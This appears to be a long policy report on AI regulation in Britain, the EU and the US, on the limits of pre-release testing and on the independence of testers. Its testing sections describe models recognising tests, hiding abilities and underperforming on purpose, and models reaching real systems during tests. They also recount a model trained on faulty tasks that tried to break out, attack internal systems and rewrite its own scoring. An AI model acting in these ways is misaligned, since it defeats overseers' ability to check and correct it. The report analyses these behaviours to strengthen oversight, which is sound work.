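The Trump administration makes the most forceful case against binding rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and called for rules that foster AI "rather than strangle it". In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control and would only encourage the technology, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House does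 not want American companies to lose ground to Chinese ones. Trump has also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

In practice the Trump administration has used compulsion when it wanted to. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary" scheme for the government to see new models. Ten days later officials barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Fable 5 model by directive, and Anthropic suspended the model for all customers to avoid violating it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. American policy therefore supports the case against published rules and international control more than the case against state power over AI companies. With a published rule, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to do.

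Industry views on binding rules vary. Meta's representative, Sherman, told MPs and peers that Britain's approach was "really thoughtful and sensible" and in some respects a model for the world. Another industry witness, Badanes, also praised it but said that strong, proportionate regulation would help to secure public trust, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would include risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators.

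### Why British ministers put international rules first

In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan argued that no country can be an "isolated island" when developers distribute capable models openly. He promised to legislate where necessary but not to rely on law alone. At Labour's conference in late September, he had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons were that Britain lacked the power stations and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

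John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban. The right to sue also doesn't affect models that companies train in California and sell in Britain, which are the ones British hospitals use.

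Narayan used the history of factory inspection to support his preference for expertise over law. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. This history also supports the case for binding rules, because a new act of Parliament created the inspectors' jobs and gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. UK AISI has no equivalent right to access a model.

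Diplomacy is also a factor. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said Britain's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington. He nevertheless urged the government to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for compulsory testing of leading models before release. More than 20 countries support the declaration, including Germany and Canada, but the United States and China do not, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

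Ritchie replies that Britain would have more to trade in negotiations if it already had its own rules. Ritchie also concedes part of the ministers' point, since a British ban on a foreign model would not stop a virus designed with it. A ban could still stop a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children. The case for waiting therefore depends on the harm, and it is weakest for the faults of ordinary products.

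### How the European Union compels checks

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. The category also includes AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. A hospital in Lyon could probably use the letter tool without triggering any of these duties, as long as the tool had no medical purpose. Software that ranked applicants for the hospital's nursing jobs would be high-risk.

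Before selling the recruitment software, its maker has to:

1. identify and reduce the risks, check that the training data suit the purpose, and test the system's accuracy, robustness and security
2. write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give the hospital instructions that allow its staff to oversee the system
3. run a quality management system covering the company's design, testing and record-keeping
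4. carry out the conformity assessment
5. sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and register the system in an EU database.

The maker of this product does the conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality system and documents against the Act. No outsider has to read them before the product is sold. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, in fewer cases than many people assume.

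| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment, exams and benefits | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Other biometric systems on the Annex III list | A notified body (for police and border uses, a public authority) |
| AI in a product that needs an outside check under another EU law | Normally a notified body, under that law |

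After the sale, the maker must monitor the system, report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and repeat the assessment if it changes the system substantially. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, which partly answers Lord Young. For most listed uses, the EU makes companies legally answerable for their own checks but requires little independent testing.

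Harmonised standards are supposed to make the duties specific. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example, but does not give a number or explain how to measure it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards to fill in such details. Companies don't have to use them, but those that do get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities start by assuming they meet the requirements the standards cover. Without a standard, each company has to interpret "appropriate" for itself, and the regulator may disagree.

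The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but by that autumn CEN and CENELEC had not finished any of them. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these rules until the standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so that companies could plan, and chose 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

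This delay is the best evidence for opponents of early binding rules. Europe passed the law before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance, and then had to wait. The delay also hurt companies that had prepared for August 2026, because rivals that did nothing got another 16 months. It is weaker evidence that laws lock in bad tests, because the Act left the tests to standards bodies, and officials postponed the duties rather than enforce them without good standards.

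The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect sooner. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, including writing documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice rather than wait for harmonised standards. Companies can sign the code as a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

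On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has none of these powers and relies on the goodwill of developers. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission no general right to do UK AISI's main work, which is testing unreleased models.

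### The British position at the end of November 2026

Andy Burnham set out the government's plan to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. The compact would rest on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street listed:

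- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, and governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which means building it for science and medicine and keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

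The second and third guardrails largely overlap with the MPs' list of gaps, but the announcement attached no penalty to either guardrail. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation.

UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to IBTimes UK, it wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, although it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

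When MPs asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first and gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. Ten days earlier, in its reply to the human rights committee, the government had again stressed the role of existing regulators. Ministers have rejected a legal "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency. A backbench bill to ban superintelligence has little chance without their support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

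British officials, however, have told developers that they expect full visibility of new models and might legislate to get it, LBC reported in September. The threat puts some pressure on companies to cooperate with the voluntary scheme, which will work only as long as they believe that legislation could follow.

### Facts that would favour each side

Supporters of a law would gain most from a clear case in which a company refused a test for its own reasons, released the model, and caused harm that the testers would probably have caught. The Mythos 5.1 episode is not such a case because of the reported American pressure. A successful use of the Commission's new powers would also help them, especially if its evaluators found a serious fault that the developer had kept quiet about.

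Opponents of binding rules have some evidence that voluntary cooperation works. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Opponents would have a stronger case if developers told the European Commission less than they tell UK AISI, or kept their best models out of Europe to avoid its rules.

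The high-risk rules can also be tested after December 2027. If small suppliers of recruitment software stop selling in the EU while large ones stay, Lord Young will have been right about incumbents. If the remaining software makes fewer unfair decisions than similar software in Britain, the duties will have achieved something even though the makers assessed themselves. Researchers would need to start measuring before the deadline to find out. If the standards arrive late again, or describe systems that nobody sells any more, the opponents' argument about timing will look much stronger.

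The ministers' position depends on what happens in Manchester. If the United States and China agree to incident reports and independent checks, Britain will have gained more by waiting than it could have from any domestic bill. If Trump keeps to the position he took at the United Nations, international principles will not come first, and ministers will need another reason for not legislating.

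## Do tests and certificates predict how deployed systems behave?

Laws and contracts can require companies to submit their products for testing. This is worthwhile only if products that do well in tests also do well on hospital wards, and there are good reasons to doubt that they always will.

### Three gaps between a test and real use

Testers often examine only the model, but patients deal with the whole system, and many of the ways the hospital's letter tool can go wrong lie outside the model. Even a test of the model may not resemble the way people use it. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, summarises advice on safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may answer the fifth badly, and a test of single questions will miss this. Small choices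 also affect the score, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the testers arrange the options. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but would be useless to someone in a crisis.

Products also change after the test. Once a supplier updates the letter tool, the test result applies to a version the hospital no longer uses, although a certificate based on that result may still be valid. Sometimes the result is out of date from the start, as when UK AISI's first figures for Mythos Preview came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners had.

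Lastly, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. When asked, the Claude models in UK AISI's sabotage tests could tell the scenarios from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that cut emissions when it detected the official test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

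Evaluation awareness was also the subject of METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR thought it might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. A model could also hide its abilities, and METR (2026) runs automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes several incidents in 2026 in which models under test got into real outside systems, in some cases after their testers had told them they were in a simulation.

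### What a clean result proves

Even without these gaps, a perfect score proves less than most people would guess. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials of a chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester finds the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

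(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. In a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but the tester can't determine that from this test.

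| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a day in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The hospital that will tolerate one missed allergy in 1,000 letters would therefore need 3,000 letters without a miss, six times as many as the 500 old cases in its test. If one miss turned up, it would need about 4,700 letters with no others. An assessor who certified the tool after 300 clean letters could rule out only a failure rate above 1 percent.

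Ontario tested each AI scribe on only two simulated consultations, too few for the 3/*n* shortcut. The exact calculation, which counts each consultation as one trial, shows that a scribe could complete both without an error and still make errors in up to 78 percent of consultations. The test could therefore expose bad scribes, but it could not show that a scribe was good.

Engineers in other industries faced this problem long ago. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, including a software architect for driver-assistance systems who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Carmakers therefore also analyse the design and add backups. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model the way an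 engineer analyses a braking circuit, so AI testers rely much more on tests.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a second language model marks the trials and catches only 80 percent of failures, the ceiling after 1,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 300 failures a day to 375.

### Why real use can be worse than the calculation

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and the tester draws them at random from the conversations the service will have. Test sets rarely meet either condition. A tester who writes 50 questions and rewords each one 20 times has 1,000 trials, but if the rewordings make little difference, they provide about as much evidence as 50 trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate is about 6 percent.

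Leaving a group of users out of the test does more damage. Suppose one conversation in 20 is in a language that the test left out, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of those. That adds 500 failures a day, more than the supposed ceiling of 300, and adding more English questions to the test would not reveal them. For the letter tool, the missing group might be patients whose notes come from another hospital.

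People who want the system to fail are harder to test for, because they choose their prompts. A trick that turns up once in 100,000 random prompts works nearly every time for someone who has learned it, and that person can share it online. UK AISI's red team used an algorithm to search for such tricks, and criminals can do the same. A failure rate is almost meaningless against attackers like these. Testers can instead report how much time and skill the break-in took; for example, the red team needed six hours with ChatGPT.

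Systems can also perform better in real use than in tests, since many testers deliberately choose difficult cases. Companies with plenty of data can predict behaviour in real use fairly well. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to forecast a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that OpenAI expected in 2 messages out of 1,000 might turn up in 3. That is accurate enough for many decisions. But the method could not detect anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. It also needs a lot of data, and an assessor checking a start-up's letter tool won't have a million conversations to work with.

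### The argument that tests cannot rule out hidden faults

More trials would narrow the statistical uncertainty. They would not help with a model that behaves well only under test, and Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build their case on this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not start to escape control and cannot cause a catastrophe.
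2. Companies and testers answer with evaluations, red teaming and documents, which record what a model produced and what procedures the company followed.
3. A model that hides a trait during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had the trait.

They conclude that such tests cannot establish that the trait is absent, however well testers design them. They call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when outsiders can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is the wrong kind for the claim.

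Seth and Sankarapu's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that tests are enough to show that a model's bias stays within limits, that it copes with specified disturbances, or that it has a particular ability. That covers most of what a hospital wants to know about a letter tool. They conclude that tests are not enough to show that a model lacks a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive.

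The third premise is very hard to dispute because it is a matter of logic, but the first is more open to doubt. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks with the access that outside testers normally get, and marked only Singapore's AI Verify as partly checkable under present conditions. But they read the original legal text for only four and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks, which is much less than requiring proof. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they are partly judging what an instrument would need to be convincing.

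They also think the problem will get worse, because companies want to release products quickly, governments want their own industries to win, and behavioural tests are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Once a law accepts behavioural tests as evidence, later laws are likely to copy it. They present this as a judgement and admit they have no measurements over time.

#### What they would add to the tests

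Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what each kind of evidence can establish, and to treat claims about hidden traits separately from ordinary ones. They also want testers such as UK AISI and METR to look inside models. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

- A *linear probe*, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the dangerous kind.
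- *Activation patching*, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find which parts cause the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the mechanism.

An outside tester would repeat each analysis inside a secure enclave, with a fixed computing budget and pass marks set in advance. The developer could agree to stricter pass marks but not looser ones. The tester would publish the outcome even if the analysis failed.

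In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes separated honest from deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, catching 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest ones. If a model deceived once in 10,000 answers, such a probe would catch nearly all 10 deceptions in 100,000 answers but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Researchers also have to train a probe on known examples of deception, so it may miss kinds that nobody has seen. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe can give reproducible results without measuring what matters, so they ask for three kinds of evidence. They estimate that enclaves can handle probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The full set of checks is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion.

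#### The best reply

Regulators may not need to know whether a model has a hidden objective if they know that the safeguards around it would prevent serious harm either way. This approach is known as *AI control*. Testers can use ordinary tests of behaviour to gather evidence that the safeguards would hold, by telling a model to attack them and counting how often it gets through.

Seth and Sankarapu answer that control addresses risks that depend on the safeguards, internal evidence addresses risks that depend on the model, and regulators need both. For a narrow product, the case for relying on control seems stronger to me than their answer allows, because a letter tool that can only write drafts has few ways to pursue a secret aim. An agent with access to a company's systems has many more. The case for control also depends on the model trying its best when testers ask it to attack, so deliberate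 underperformance is again a problem.

Pre-release tests would be more convincing if testers routinely caught hidden objectives without looking inside the model. UK AISI's sabotage tests come close. Testers could see from Mythos Preview's private reasoning that it was disguising sabotage. But catching one model doesn't show that the models they didn't catch have no hidden objectives.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

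In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one. Its eight claims about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, include that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably stop most harmful conduct. The report lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limitations.

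In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

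METR's reviewers could confirm little for themselves, because they assessed the argument in Anthropic's internal version of the report without using other sources or running tests to check its facts. They described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

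I think METR's review was useful outside checking, even though it reached the same overall verdict as the company. A reader of Anthropic's report alone would have believed that several layers of protection kept the risk low. METR's verdict rests on one layer, the models' limited abilities, and that protection weakens with every new release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own tests in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

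METR had much better access for a second review, which drew on extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might dangerously speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A light reading of a company's argument is less likely to produce a factual disagreement like this.

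Both reviews also had the problem that products change after they are tested. The reviews covered July's models, and by the time METR published them in October and November, Anthropic had built Mythos 5.1.

### What UK AISI told the Prime Minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of UK AISI, Britain's government AI testing body, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham asked them to publish the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day. They also warned about AI companies using AI to build their next models, writing that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in the Straits Times'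 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The directors were writing about future systems, and they reported a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, not evidence that they will fail. Their letter therefore gives a hospital no new reason to distrust its discharge letters. It does raise a problem for the theory behind the British programme, because Burnham has asked the same institute to publish details of international standards. A standard can require a company to use the best available techniques, but if the directors are right, a company could fully comply without anyone knowing whether its next model was safe.

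### Faults that testing found and developers fixed

Testing can be worth paying for even if it doesn't prove a system safe. One bad letter shows that the tool can write bad letters, a possibility that 500 good ones don't rule out. The case for testing is therefore much stronger when the aim is to find faults than when it is to approve systems. Ministers credit UK AISI's findings with changes to the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

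A company can use its own tests to trace a fault back to its cause. Developers train models partly by rewarding success on practice tasks, and a model sometimes learns to exploit a loophole in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Anthropic saw signs of this in Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month to review them all, and found loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 percent of those in use.

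Anthropic then tested whether the loopholes mattered by training a model on 80 of the faulty tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attack internal systems and rewrite its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released behaved in a comparable way, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). This was a proper experiment with a comparison group, and a developer can repair the fault it exposed. However, Anthropic was describing its own work, and it accepted that reward hacking is not the only cause of misalignment.

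Outside reviewers have also got companies to change their safety arguments, though with less certain results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. But in the updated edition of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

If a developer repairs a model by training it on the cases it failed, the model will pass those cases next time, but nobody will know whether it has improved or only learned the test. Cotra (2026) makes this complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* about the alignment scores that companies publish, since outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game them. Testers therefore have to write new cases after each repair, which costs money.

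### Testing the whole product, and testing it again

Testing the finished application, as BSI's performance testing and Singapore's assurance pilot do, removes much of the gap between how a model performs in tests and how a product built on it behaves, but each result still covers only one version on one date.

Checking the product while people use it addresses more of the problem. Suppose the hospital's staff reread 50 letters every week, chosen at random from those the tool has just written. These letters are about real patients, so the rule of three applies properly, and there is no test for the model to detect. If the staff found no misses in 60 weeks, they would have checked 3,000 letters, enough to support the hospital's limit of one miss in 1,000.

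The count starts again whenever the supplier changes the model, and few suppliers will leave a model unchanged for 60 weeks. Weekly checks are better at catching sudden deterioration. If an update pushed the error rate to 5 percent, the staff would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one bad letter in the first week. If the rate rose only to 1 percent, the chance would be about 40 percent, and they might need several weeks to notice.

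AI companies are trying their own continuous check, with outside experts working inside the company as *embedded evaluators*. Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, question staff and examine how the company deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They might notice a developing problem that a test of the finished model would miss, but they would not see what the supplier of a letter tool or the hospital did with the model afterwards.

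Buyers can also rely less on predicting how the model will behave. Bosch and colleagues describe engineers who treat the model as untrustworthy and build protections around it. The hospital could add an ordinary program that compares every letter with the patient's allergy record and blocks any letter that leaves out an allergy. If the tool missed an allergy in 0.6 percent of letters, the most that 500 clean cases would allow, and the program caught 95 percent of the misses, about 3 letters in 10,000 would still go out with an allergy missing. That is well within the hospital's limit, and testers can check a simple program far more thoroughly than a language model. The calculation holds only if the tool and the program fail independently. If the tool missed the allergy because the link to the records was down, the program would probably miss it too.

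## Can the testers stay independent?

The hospital can reread 50 letters a week without anyone's permission, but a body that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer to provide it and its own government's permission to release the results. A patient who hears that outsiders checked a model can reasonably ask what the testers were able to see, whether they could publish what they found, and whether they would have lost their access or their jobs over an unfavourable result.

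In 2026, UK AISI had trouble mostly with access, and its American counterpart, CAISI, mostly with publication. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the pressure came from the White House rather than from AI companies.

### The September dispute over access

At the start of September 2026, UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times soon reported that UK AISI had never received it. ITPro noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Comparable American organisations did get the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

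Anthropic did not explain the decision. It said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to reach partners abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He added that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). That was accurate, but the AI companies decide which models are in that range.

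On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the White House had the same policy for every new frontier model.

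The request put British testers second in the queue but did not forbid them from testing. Testers often have only the last days before a launch, so a company that waited for both governments would have to delay its product. No British law requires it to wait.

Commentators drew different conclusions. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the US government would increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years "is unserious". If McBride is right, a British law would help less than Newton-Rex hopes, because American officials could still tell American companies what to do.

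Britain has since regained at least part of its access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so companies could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Better evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

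It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving access. It published findings alongside UK AISI on 23 October, but they concerned the older model, Mythos 5. American officials interrupted and then restored the access, with no change in British law or the institute's conduct.

### What the American testers may publish

CAISI has had more trouble publishing its results than getting models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down.

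In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, went further and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. The White House did not address the halt in its reply. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI plans, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

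CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, reports that the next director left after a few months and that the head of NIST has filled in since. It also quotes two former officials who said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this shows that officials punished anyone for a verdict, since the April director had no time to reach one, but the next director will know how quickly the job can end.

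The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that the president had commissioned from a council of advisers. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right, because Britain's original Taskforce reported directly to the Prime Minister, which made it more influential. But the British testers kept publishing, while the Americans mostly stopped publishing assessments of models.

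Some work still reached the public. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out in July, but no American company had reason to mind an unflattering verdict on a Chinese model. In October, FedScoop credited Scale AI, the centre's private partner, with publishing the DualChem test. Work on methods is also appearing again. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Such a guide is useful to other testers, but it doesn't show which company's model did badly.

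The new American testing framework is also secret. Trump's order of 2 June called for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said in August that the framework had been completed on time and would measure how well advanced models can hack. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the administration has declined to make the framework public, which worried people in Washington and London.

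Some secrecy is justified, because testers have to protect their questions and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. But the administration could say which models it tests, what counts as a worrying result and what happens next without helping criminals. While those rules stay secret, readers learn almost nothing about a model from the fact that it went through the American process.

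One rule did leak out. The reviews will cover only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The framework leaves out models that anyone can download, although testing before release matters most for these because nobody can recall them from thousands of private computers. A developer can switch off a closed model if a fault turns up later, as Anthropic did in June.

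### How voluntary testing turned into control over releases

In his order, Trump also promised that the voluntary process would not become a licensing regime. Ten days after he signed it, the government sent Anthropic a directive under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not readily separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

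Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, and it regarded that method as narrow. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because neither side published the evidence.

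The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company's efforts to address the risks had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June his department lifted the directive, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after they lost it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated reversals and noted that the ban had also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries. ITPro reported that Anthropic ended the dispute partly by offering the US government wider early access to its models. Early access was voluntary under the order of 2 June, but by the end of the month it was part of a deal to get two products back on sale.

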